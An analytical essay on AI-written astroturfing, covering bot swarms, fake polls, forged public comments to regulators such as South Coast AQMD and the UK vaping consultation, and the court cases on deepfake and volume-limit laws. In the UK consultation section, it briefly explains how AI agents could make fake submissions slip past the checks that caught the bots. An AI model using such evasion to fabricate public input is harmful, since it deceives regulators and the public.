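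In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people discussed a topic in a group chat with three AI agents and reported their opinion and confidence after each round. Sometimes all three agents disagreed with the participant, and sometimes only one did. This design can show whether people yield to a majority of AI agents, but not whether they mistake the agents' views for public opinion.

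Data from real platforms have the same limitation. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* studied people who discussed climate change on X and were contacted by bots. It found that bots were so common that active users were unlikely to avoid them, and that the effect of contact on people's feelings about the climate movement depended on how much they had supported it before. But the tone of a person's posts doesn't show how many other people they think share their view.

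Fear of bots can also mislead people. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* points out that people may dismiss accounts that disagree with them as bots. Suppose a feed contains 50 genuine posts for a tax and 50 against. A supporter who dismisses 20 of the opposing posts as bots will count 50 posts for the tax and 30 against, and conclude that about 62 per cent of people agree with her. An opponent who does the same to supporting posts will conclude that about 62 per cent oppose the tax. Both have a distorted picture of public support, even though nobody has sent any fake posts.

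### What a simulation adds

Researchers can hardly release a swarm into a real election, so some have simulated one. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) modeled a social network with 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 campaign accounts, all run by a language model. They ran each campaign 13 times and compared each run with a matching one that had no campaign accounts. Three of the researchers also worked on the article about swarms.

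Each campaign shifted the simulated users' views in the intended direction. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 more than in the matching runs. A campaign against public institutions lowered trust in them by 0.34. About half the users had some contact with a campaign account.

These shifts depend on a formula that the researchers wrote. Each time a simulated user sees a relevant post, the program calculates how much the user's attitude changes by multiplying several numbers, including how persuasive another AI model rates the post, how much the user trusts its source and how often the user has seen it before. The simulation can therefore show that such a campaign would run and how its posts would spread under stated assumptions, but Olejnik and colleagues say that it does not estimate real-world persuasion.

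The formula also has no term for how many other people seem to agree. If the other numbers were equal, a post would have the same effect whether it came from a lone account or from the fiftieth account to take the same line. Schroeder and colleagues think the harm comes from the apparent majority, so even if its assumptions hold, the simulation does not test their main claim.

### Bots in Georgia and polls that nobody took

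Cyabra, a company that looks for signs of manipulation online, studied Georgia's race for governor in the 2026 midterms. At busy times, such as the week of a debate, up to one in four replies on X came from accounts that it classed as inauthentic, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). Hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts or whether they were in the United States.

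The figure is best treated as an upper estimate because it covers peak periods and comes from a company with a commercial interest in finding manipulation. Detection methods can also mistake real people for fake accounts, since genuine viewers post within seconds of one another when a candidate stumbles in a live debate. If 10 of every 100 replies are fake, a method that catches all of them but wrongly flags one in six of the other 90 will flag 25 in total, or one in four.

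The accounts also attacked both candidates. That might have made Georgians think their neighbours were angrier than they were, but it is hard to see whose support it inflated. The estimate counts accounts and doesn't measure what people concluded from them.

People can also fake public support more directly, without bots. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies published two fake polls in the summer of 2026. The firm later admitted that it had faked both and called them a social experiment. One showed Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point. The other put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, nearly 12 points ahead of her rival. Bass cited it in a post as a sign that her campaign was gaining momentum, then deleted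 the post after the poll turned out to be fake.

Nobody can tell from Crowley's narrow win whether the fake poll moved any votes. But a false percentage can mislead people about public opinion much more efficiently than 20,000 letters, because it states the size of the majority directly instead of leaving readers to infer it from the number of messages. A limit on AI-written messages would have no effect on false percentages.

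### The measurement that would settle it

An experiment that could settle the argument would have to keep the content of the advocacy the same and change only how many people seem to be behind it. Researchers could choose a local issue, commission a reliable poll to find out how many people really support each side, and then show participants one of four versions of a social media feed:

- a feed with no posts from the campaign
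- a feed in which one account makes ten arguments for the campaign's side
- a feed in which 50 accounts that look like ordinary residents make the same ten arguments in different words
- the same feed of 50 accounts, each with a label that names the sponsor

Afterwards, the researchers would ask participants for their own opinion and, separately, how many of every 100 residents they think support the proposal. Paying for accurate answers to the second question would discourage people from giving the answer they hope is true. The poll has to survey real people. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that opinion research could lose its connection with the public if researchers replace human answers with AI-generated ones.

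Parts of this design already exist. *The Impact of Social Media Comments on Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behavior*, a trial that ran from February to August 2026, showed people identical posts about racial justice with comments that took different sides, then measured their beliefs about what others think and their real donations. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) places people in small networks without telling them which of their neighbours are AI. A new experiment would also need to vary the number of accounts and the sponsor's label.

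The experiment would not have to be unusually large. If participants' estimates typically vary by about 20 points, detecting a two-point difference between two of the feeds takes roughly 1,600 people per feed, or about 6,300 in all. That is slightly fewer than the 6,923 people in the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders.

Comparing one account with 50 would show whether the apparent number of speakers misleads people, beyond any effect of the arguments. If it does, the labelled feed would show whether naming the sponsor corrects the error. The case for a limit on volume would lose most of its factual basis if people's estimates of public support returned to normal once they knew that Acme Energy ran all 50 accounts. If their estimates stayed high, supporters of a limit would have much better evidence than they have now.

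A second stage would have to use people's ordinary feeds, because participants in a laboratory look at whatever researchers show them. Volunteers could install software that adds the posts to their feeds for a few weeks and answer the same two questions at the start and the end. Researchers would also need to find out how many people a real campaign reaches. If 50 accounts raise the estimates of those who see them by ten points, but only 1 per cent of voters see them, the average estimate across all voters rises by a tenth of a point.

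The direction of the error matters as well as its size. If 50 per cent of residents support the tax but people who have seen no posts guess 35, a swarm that raises their guess to 45 has made it more accurate by deceiving them. And 50 real members of a tenants' union who let AI write their posts would produce the same feed as 50 invented residents. Readers would draw the same conclusion from both, so a legislature could not use experiments on readers to decide which of the two to forbid.

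## Do fabricated comments change official decisions?

Misjudging public opinion matters more when a regulator does it than when a voter does, because a regulator can settle a policy for millions of people. Officials also leave records, such as minutes and votes, so it should be easier to find out whether false messages misled them. People have filed enormous numbers of false comments since at least 2017, but evidence that the comments changed a decision is much harder to find.

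### Before ChatGPT

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, proposed repealing net neutrality rules that stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received 22 million comments, about 18 million of them fake, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). The New York Attorney General's report *Fake Comments* (2021) traced most of the fakes to two sources.

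A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, produced about 8.5 million fake comments. It used lead generators, firms that collect people's details in exchange for things like gift cards and prize entries. The firms had agreed to get each person's permission before filing a comment, but several used names they already had and made up the permission. A 19-year-old college student filed about 7.7 million comments for keeping the rules, using software-generated names. Another 1.6 million fake comments for keeping the rules came from a source that investigators could not identify. Three lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay a total of more than $4 million, and three more agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000.

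That December, the commission voted three to two to repeal the rules, as its Republican majority had proposed in the spring. The fake comments probably had little effect on the decision. By the Attorney General's figures, about 9.3 million of them favoured keeping the rules and 8.5 million favoured repeal, so counting them would have moved a commissioner slightly towards keeping the rules.

Many of the 2017 comments recycled a template, which made them easier to spot. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested whether a language model could write comments without this weakness. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Weiss used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. A bot submitted 1,001 of them, 55 per cent of the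 1,810 comments the federal government received. Weiss then withdrew them. In a separate test, 108 people tried to tell the machine's comments from human ones and were right 49.6 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe sending 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators, some written by people and others by GPT-3. The response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the emails GPT-3 wrote.

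Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, which would probably pass for human at least as well. But Weiss withdrew the comments before they could affect anything, and a legislator's office can answer a letter politely without changing anyone's vote.

### The vote on gas heaters

The most serious claim that fabricated comments changed a decision concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent about two years on Rules 1111 and 1121, which cover gas furnaces and water heaters. These appliances emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

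Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) explains that the rules would have set manufacturers rising sales targets for zero-emission models, from 30 per cent in 2027 to 90 per cent in 2036. Manufacturers would have paid a surcharge on gas appliances sold beyond the target, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. People could still have kept their gas heaters or bought new ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

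Then more than 20,000 emails arrived opposing the rules. Items on the board's agenda usually draw only a handful of comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells what it calls an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

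CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If so, it got about one email for every 25 people contacted. Even if each of the 20,000 emails came from a different person who agreed with it, the senders would make up about one in every 850 residents.

South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121* records that the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules on June 6, 2025. The board sent them back to a committee and, by March 2026, had not set a date for another vote.

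### What five answers can show

The emails made the agency's staff suspicious. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the executive officer, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff wrote to 172 of the people named on the emails to ask whether they had sent them. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

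Five answers are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were forged. Three denials out of five would put the share at 60 per cent, or 12,000 emails. But even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 per cent, or roughly 2,900 to 18,900 forged emails. If the true share were 15 per cent, about one in every 40 random samples of five people would still include three or more who denied writing.

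The five were also unlikely to be a random sample, because 167 people did not reply and the decision to reply probably depended on the answer. Somebody who learns that a stranger has used her name may be angry enough to write back, while somebody who really sent the email may see no reason to. On the other hand, if the sponsor made up the person or the email address, nobody is there to reply. Either pattern could produce exactly what the staff saw:

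- Suppose 30 of the 172 emails were forged. If 10 per cent of the victims replied but only 1.4 per cent of the real senders did, staff would get three denials and two confirmations. The true share of forgeries would be 17 per cent.
- Suppose 150 were forged, mostly with addresses that nobody reads. If 2 per cent of those people replied and 9 per cent of the real senders did, staff would again get three denials and two confirmations. The true share would be 87 per cent.

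Sending more emails wouldn't solve this. To estimate the share to within five percentage points, the agency would need about 380 answers, which at the same response rate would mean writing to about 13,000 people. It still wouldn't know why the other 12,600 hadn't replied. It would do better to choose 100 senders at random and phone or visit them until nearly all had answered. The margin of error would be about ten points, but the estimate would be mostly free of the bias caused by people not replying.

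A Sierra Club campaigner also reached four people on the list, and all four said they had not written. That makes seven denials out of nine, but the Sierra Club supported the rules, and nobody has shown that the campaigner chose the four at random. Some people may also have forgotten a form they clicked through. The denials are a good reason to investigate, since one forged letter can be enough for a fraud case, but they do not measure how many emails were forged.

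### Did AI write the emails?

Government Technology's headline says AI-generated comments swayed the board, but the article says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. Clevinger has since denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed to Takemura that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The company also denies sending any email without consent.

CiviClick describes its product as software that helps real people write. According to QOSHE, the platform asks a supporter how, say, a tax increase would affect her budget, then turns the answer into a personal email. It also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club doesn't believe the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency examined the emails' language and metadata and found them suspect, but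 had not definitively concluded that AI wrote them.

Other firms may have been involved. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a database built by groups that supported the rules, attributes most of the comments it holds to bulk filings by political firms. It names CiviClick and the Sacramento firm Swing Strategies, but gives no figure for how many of the residents consented.

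Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early in two rounds of outreach. If too few people agree to send emails, a firm that has promised a certain number has a reason to fabricate the rest, as the lead generators did in 2017. This motive isn't evidence that CiviClick fabricated any.

Advocates asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* reports that twenty-two state and local officials also asked Bonta and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the Bay Area. Prosecutors could demand the company's records of who consented, which would reveal far more than another round of emails. As of mid-March 2026, nobody had opened a formal investigation, and the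 air district was considering checking the names more aggressively and creating a secure portal for future comments.

### Other reasons to vote no

Klink said that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but he said it in a sponsored article promoting the campaign, so he had reason to exaggerate. The Los Angeles Times investigation is more useful because it relied on people inside the agency, who thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The reason it gives is that the number of emails was so unusual. That makes it likely that the board noticed them, but it doesn't show whether anyone voted differently as a result.

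For the rules to pass, at least two of the seven members who voted no would have had to vote yes, since one switch would only have produced a tie. The members had plenty of other reasons to vote no:

- Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, threatened to sue. On the day of the vote he warned regulators that if they passed illegal bans or penalties on gas appliances, "we'll see you in court", as Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings two years earlier, so the threat was not an empty one.
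- Nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count. Antonio Villaraigosa, a Democratic candidate for governor, asked the board to reject them two days before the vote, according to San Diego Voice & Viewpoint.
- The rules would have cost people money. Board member Janet Nguyen objected to raising the price of household appliances, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported on the day. Another member, V. Manuel Perez, gave the burden on homeowners and small businesses as his reason, in a statement published as *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025).

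Nguyen and Perez gave reasons that would have existed without CiviClick, though politicians don't always give their real reasons. A member swayed by 20,000 emails might still cite the price of water heaters. The emails could also have reinforced the other pressures by convincing a nervous member that voters would forgive a no vote.

The Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, written by supervisors who also sit on the air board, instead credits the defeat of the rules to more than 250 people who "spoke out against" them. Government Technology reports that about 250 people joined the meeting, including supporters of the rules, and Floodlight also reports testimony on both sides. So the supervisors overstated public opposition without using software, by including real people who spoke in support of the rules.

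### Emails to the Bay Area's regulators

The Bay Area campaign gives firmer evidence of misused names, though on a much smaller scale. In 2025, members of the Bay Area Air District's board received emails asking for studies of how its regulations would affect the local economy. The Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by the business-backed Bay Area Council, ran the campaign through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI.

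A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. Reporters for the San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* then confirmed that at least ten had been sent in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). That is at least 12 per cent of the 85, because the other 75 emails include some in the names of people who never spoke to a reporter, as well as some in the names of people who had agreed. The 12 per cent can't be applied to any other campaign.

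Nobody has identified a decision that the emails changed. They went privately to individual board members, so the people named as senders could not come across them in a public file. The emails asked the district to analyse the economic effects of its rules, which it already does because the law requires it. An official who knew this might have wondered how much the senders knew about the subject.

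CiviClick has also faced complaints in North Carolina over emails that supported a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to people they took to be constituents and discovered that those people had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them. A commissioner can check a few dozen messages by answering them, but that's hardly practical for a board that receives 20,000.

### Bots in a British consultation

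In October 2023, the UK government consulted the public on a plan to phase out smoking and restrict vaping, including limits on disposable vapes. It reported in *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) that it had received 118,756 responses and identified 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent, as the work of bots. The public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026.

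Fake responses to the UK's consultation on disposable vapes would have reversed its result if officials had counted them. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 81.3 per cent of all responses opposed restrictions, while 79.6 per cent of the 27,921 responses that officials accepted as genuine supported them. The government excluded the bot responses, and the ban went ahead.

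Every flagged response consisted only of multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered just three questions. News coverage called the bots AI, but a short script could have submitted these responses. Maani and Gilmore did not identify the technology or the sender, although they thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign. They also could not check the government's classification, because the government refused to release the underlying data. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the work as the first peer-reviewed evidence of large-scale automated interference in a formal consultation on public health.

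The government caught these bots because their answers didn't fit the path that a person filling in the form would follow, and many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses. An AI agent that completed the form in order, at a human pace and from many addresses, would show none of these signs. Officials might still have been suspicious of the total, because the bots skipped most of the consultation. Its other vaping proposals had broad support, so overwhelming opposition to this one would have looked strange. A more careful sponsor would have had the bots answer the other questions too.

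It is hard to say what would have happened if nobody had noticed. The government had announced its plans before the consultation opened, and it also cited a poll in its report in which about three-quarters of adults supported limits on how shops and manufacturers promote vapes. A minister could have cited the poll if they already wanted the ban, or the 81 per cent if they wanted an excuse to drop it.

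### A million comments from one form

Until September 2026, one person could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov, the US government website for comments on proposed federal rules, with a single comment. Anyone who attached a file could say that it contained comments from more than one person and enter any number up to 999,999. The site added that number to the total displayed for the docket, the public file on a proposal.

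Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested the loophole on a docket of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land. The comment count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal to revise federal grant rules, when the real number was about 164,000.

Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules. In most cases the number of comments received was close to the number posted, but a maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft showed 656,575 received and four posted. They can't prove that somebody inflated the figure, though it is hard to believe that so many people had views on the order. Other gaps have innocent explanations. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency often posts a single letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

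The agency that runs the site removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026, but has not corrected the old totals. The false totals were more likely to mislead reporters and members of Congress than the officials writing the rules, who have the comments themselves. No evidence has emerged that a false total changed a federal rule.

### What would have happened without the false comments

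False comments changed a decision only if the decision would have been different without them. Showing that they existed and that the decision went their way isn't enough. The question needs to be answered separately for comments from invented people, comments sent in real people's names without their consent, and comments that AI helped write but real people approved.

The clearest cases involving invented people are the student's 7.7 million comments in 2017 and the British bots, and both campaigns lost. This is only slightly reassuring, because we mostly know about the campaigns that somebody caught. As Maani told the Guardian, "what we can't catch, we don't know about". If such a campaign succeeded undetected, the result would look like an ordinary decision that followed public opinion.

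Comments sent without consent are the main worry at South Coast, but the forged emails may not have decided the vote, even if the 20,000 emails as a whole did. The forged share is uncertain, but even a high share would leave many genuine emails. If 17 per cent were forged, about 16,600 were genuine, and if 87 per cent were forged, about 2,600 were genuine. Even at 95 per cent, the board would have had 1,000 genuine emails on an item that would normally attract a handful. A member who was alarmed by 20,000 emails might well have been alarmed by 2,600.

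The exception would be if almost all of the emails were forged, or if the board had known that many were. Members who learned before the vote that a consultant was using people's names without asking might have distrusted the whole campaign, including the genuine letters, and asked who was paying for it. The forgeries could therefore have affected the decision because the board didn't know about them, as well as by adding to the number of emails.

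If real people agreed to the emails and AI only helped with the wording, any effect on the vote came from residents telling the board what they wanted. Members could still have misread the total by mistaking an organised campaign for a spontaneous one. Klink thought the emails worked partly because the staff "are not used to getting tens of thousands". The board might have been less impressed if it had known that a consultant had approached half a million people to get those emails, whether people or AI wrote them.

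It's plausible that emails influenced the South Coast decision, but there isn't enough evidence to say that they changed it, and even less to say that forged or AI-written ones did. The effect on procedure is easier to see. The air district is considering human verification for every comment, the federal website has changed its form, and a California senator has proposed SB 1159, which would let agencies ignore comments from AI systems.

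## Could a ban or a volume limit on AI political speech survive in court?

A ban or volume limit punishes the sender, while a law like SB 1159 changes what agencies have to read. No American court seems to have ruled on a cap on AI-written political messages. The closest laws courts have reviewed are bans on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Twenty states had election deepfake laws by the end of 2024, according to *Political Deepfakes and Elections*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

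### California's ban on election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and, on September 17, signed two laws on deceptive election media, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble also sued, and the court combined their cases with his.

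AB 2839 applied to people who made or shared altered audio or video that a reasonable person would take for a real recording, if it was likely to harm a candidate's chances or falsely undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages. Parody was legal only with a label, which would often have filled the whole screen.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down California's AB 2839 in August 2025 (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, 2025). He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections, punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than everyone else. California compared the law to the old rules against defamation and fraud. Mendez answered that those rules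 require actual harm, while AB 2839 covered fakes that were only "reasonably likely" to cause it.

He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections. One of the state's examples was a robocall in Joe Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the 2024 primary. But the state had less restrictive options. It could rely on existing privacy, copyright and defamation law, ban only false statements about when and how to vote, or let only harmed candidates sue.

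California could also leave the problem to counter-speech, true speech that answers false speech. The state's expert said deepfakes spread too fast for governments to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections X users write for one another, and to Grok, the platform's chatbot. Mendez found no substantial evidence that such methods would fail. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, welcomes this as a guide for other lawmakers. But the expert evidence Mendez quotes is that the tools can work at scale and that people already use them. It doesn't show that voters who see a fake also see the correction or believe it. Under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that the alternatives would fail, so this gap in the evidence hurt California.

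The result was unsurprising, since courts had struck down laws against false campaign statements in Ohio, Minnesota and Massachusetts over the previous decade, as Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI* explains. Mendez's order protects only the people who sued, so California could in theory still enforce AB 2839 against others.

### Why the rule for platforms failed separately

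AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to let users report election deepfakes, to respond to reports within 36 hours, and to remove some fakes within 72 hours and label others. If a platform didn't, candidates and officials could ask a court to order it to comply.

Judge Mendez blocked AB 2655 for X and Rumble without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post and overrides any state law that treats a platform as the publisher of somebody else's material. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes the reasons he gave in court. He said that taking posts down is what publishers do and that adding a label is similar to editing. He also accepted that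 platforms could hardly comply, since they can't know what every politician has said. The law covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections alone.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides had filed their main briefs on AB 2655 by March 2026. The state argues that the law doesn't treat platforms as publishers, because it gives them no editorial choice about what to remove. If that were right, a state could avoid Section 230 by making its orders strict enough, which would leave little of the federal protection. During the appeal, California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any platform that Section 230 protects.

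Section 230 would also be an obstacle for a state that limited the volume of posts and told X to delete everything over the limit. The state would have to fine the sponsor instead, because Section 230 doesn't protect people from liability for their own posts. Platforms may still find the defence expensive to use. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to Fight...* (Cope, 2026) describes an August ruling that platforms cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant them Section 230 immunity.

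### Hawaii and Minnesota

Hawaii made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive AI-made or digitally altered advertisements about a candidate or ballot question between February and the general election. One image that Dawn O'Brien, a resident, wanted to post showed Donald Trump endorsing the state's governor, Josh Green, for re-election, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down the law, holding that it discriminated by content and speaker, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Hawaii did not appeal. In May it agreed to pay the challengers' legal fees, according to *Case closed* (2026), a statement from their lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom.

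Minnesota's law has lasted longer, but no judge has upheld it on the merits. It bans spreading a deepfake without the depicted person's consent to injure a candidate or influence an election, during periods that include the 90 days before the vote. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked for an order blocking the law, but the Eighth Circuit appeals court refused. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026) that Kohls could not challenge the law because his labelled parodies did not break it. Franson could sue because she had shared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video, but she had voted for the law herself and then waited 16 months to challenge it. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* shows that the two asked for a rehearing in March 2026. X sued separately, and in December 2025 a judge found that the company had not shown the law could harm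 it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*.

### From fake videos to honest letters

AB 2839 covered only audio and visual media, so it would not have applied to 20,000 letters against a school tax. Such letters might contain no false statements about anyone. If California cannot ban realistic fakes of candidates, it will have even more trouble banning honest opinions written with AI's help.

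A cap on the number of letters avoids some of Mendez's objections because it would apply to both sides, and no judge would have to decide whether a message was false or hurt a candidate. But the interest he found compelling would be harder to invoke. California had examples of fake recordings that might trick people out of voting, while mass letters about a tax don't stop anyone from voting.

Counter-speech also works differently against an honest letter than against a fabricated quote. A candidate can deny the quote, and a fact-checker can confirm the denial, but the letter contains nothing false to deny. If readers have misjudged how many people agree with the letter, they need a reliable poll or the name of the sponsor, and a state can supply either without limiting anyone's speech.

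Forged letters are much closer to deepfakes. Hawaii's law covered "any information" made with AI or other digital technology that showed a person engaging in speech that never took place. Read literally, that could include an email falsely signed with a real woman's name that urges voters to reject a ballot measure. Mendez's suggestions for narrowing AB 2839 would suit a law against such forgeries, which could require actual harm and allow only the person impersonated to sue.

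### Sound trucks and robocalls

The Supreme Court has been more tolerant of limits on how people deliver a message. In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), it voted five to four to uphold a Trenton, New Jersey, ordinance against sound trucks that made "loud and raucous" noise. Charles Kovacs had used one to comment on a labour dispute. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that people can refuse a pamphlet but can hardly escape a loudspeaker. He added that the Constitution did not protect sound trucks just because they reached crowds cheaply, since other ways remained open. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the ordinance favoured people who could afford newspapers and radio stations.

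Reed's remark about cheapness could help defend a cap on AI messages. But the city was dealing with noise, and people can scroll past a post far more easily than they can ignore a loudspeaker.

The federal robocall law is a closer match because it restricts the use of a machine. Since 1991 it has barred most artificial or recorded-voice calls to mobile phones, including political ones, unless the person called has agreed. In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial judges need not accept the FCC's reading of the law, so a caller can still dispute the ruling in court. The FCC fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million under a different law, for disguising the number he was calling from.

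The FCC allows a campaign to make no more than three recorded political calls to the same home landline in 30 days without consent. This limit protects each household from annoyance, but it barely restricts a campaign's total output. A campaign could still make three million calls a month by calling a million landlines three times each.

*Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) shows how an exception can endanger such a law. In 2015 Congress exempted calls collecting debts owed to the federal government from its ban on robocalls. Political consultants, who wanted to make robocalls too, argued that the exception made the whole ban content-based. Six justices agreed that Congress had unlawfully favoured debt collection over political speech. But seven thought the remedy was to remove the exception and keep the ban, so the consultants still could not make their calls.

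State robocall laws have followed the same pattern. Federal appeals courts struck down South Carolina's in 2015 and Montana's in 2019 because they singled out political calls and some other kinds. Another appeals court upheld Indiana's more general law in 2017, rejecting a challenge from a veterans' group that wanted to make political calls. A state that wants to restrict political bots should therefore expect to restrict commercial bots as well.

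A general law can also restrict too much speech. Virginia made it a crime to send bulk email with false routing information, and a felony if the sender tried to reach more than 10,000 recipients in a day. In 2008 the state's highest court overturned the convictions of a commercial spammer, Jeremy Jaynes, because the law would also have punished anonymous political and religious emails.

### Would a cap on automated posts be content-neutral?

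A volume limit that never mentions politics can still count as content-based if lawmakers passed it because of how audiences react to speech. The Supreme Court repeated this rule in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a case about buffer zones around abortion clinics. The rule is a serious problem for the distortion argument because a thousand posts change apparent support only through what readers conclude from them, whereas noise from a sound truck disturbs people whatever the message.

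The state could answer that it wants to keep readers from misjudging the number of speakers, which can happen whichever side the posts support. This is a fair reason to think the cap doesn't discriminate by viewpoint, but a weaker reason to call it content-neutral, because the harm still comes from what readers believe after reading the posts.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) gives the state another way to defend a ban or limit. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it shut out of the United States. The government said it wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users and from secretly manipulating what they saw. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the law restricted speech, but upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. The justices relied on the concern about data collection, which was unrelated to content, and found that Congress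 would have passed the law for that reason alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the Court had not relied on the concern about manipulation, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

A judge could therefore uphold a cap that has a neutral purpose, such as reducing spam, even if some lawmakers also worried about false majorities. But Congress had a long record on data collection, and the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. A legislature that held hearings about fake majorities and mentioned spam only in the bill's preamble would have trouble showing that it would have passed the cap because of spam alone.

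A recent case about "like" counts, which show users how many people approve of something, is also discouraging. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel that mostly refused to block a California law on children's use of social media. The one exception was a rule that platforms hide like counts from children by default, because the panel thought the state had less restrictive ways to protect their mental health. If a state may not hide an accurate count from children to protect their health, it will have difficulty regulating the impression of popularity that adults get from posts.

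### A model cap under intermediate scrutiny

Suppose a state tried to learn from all these cases and passed the following law:

> No person may send more than 200 automated messages in any 24 hours to people who do not follow the sending account. A message is automated if no human approved it before it was sent. Messages from all accounts a person runs or pays for count together.

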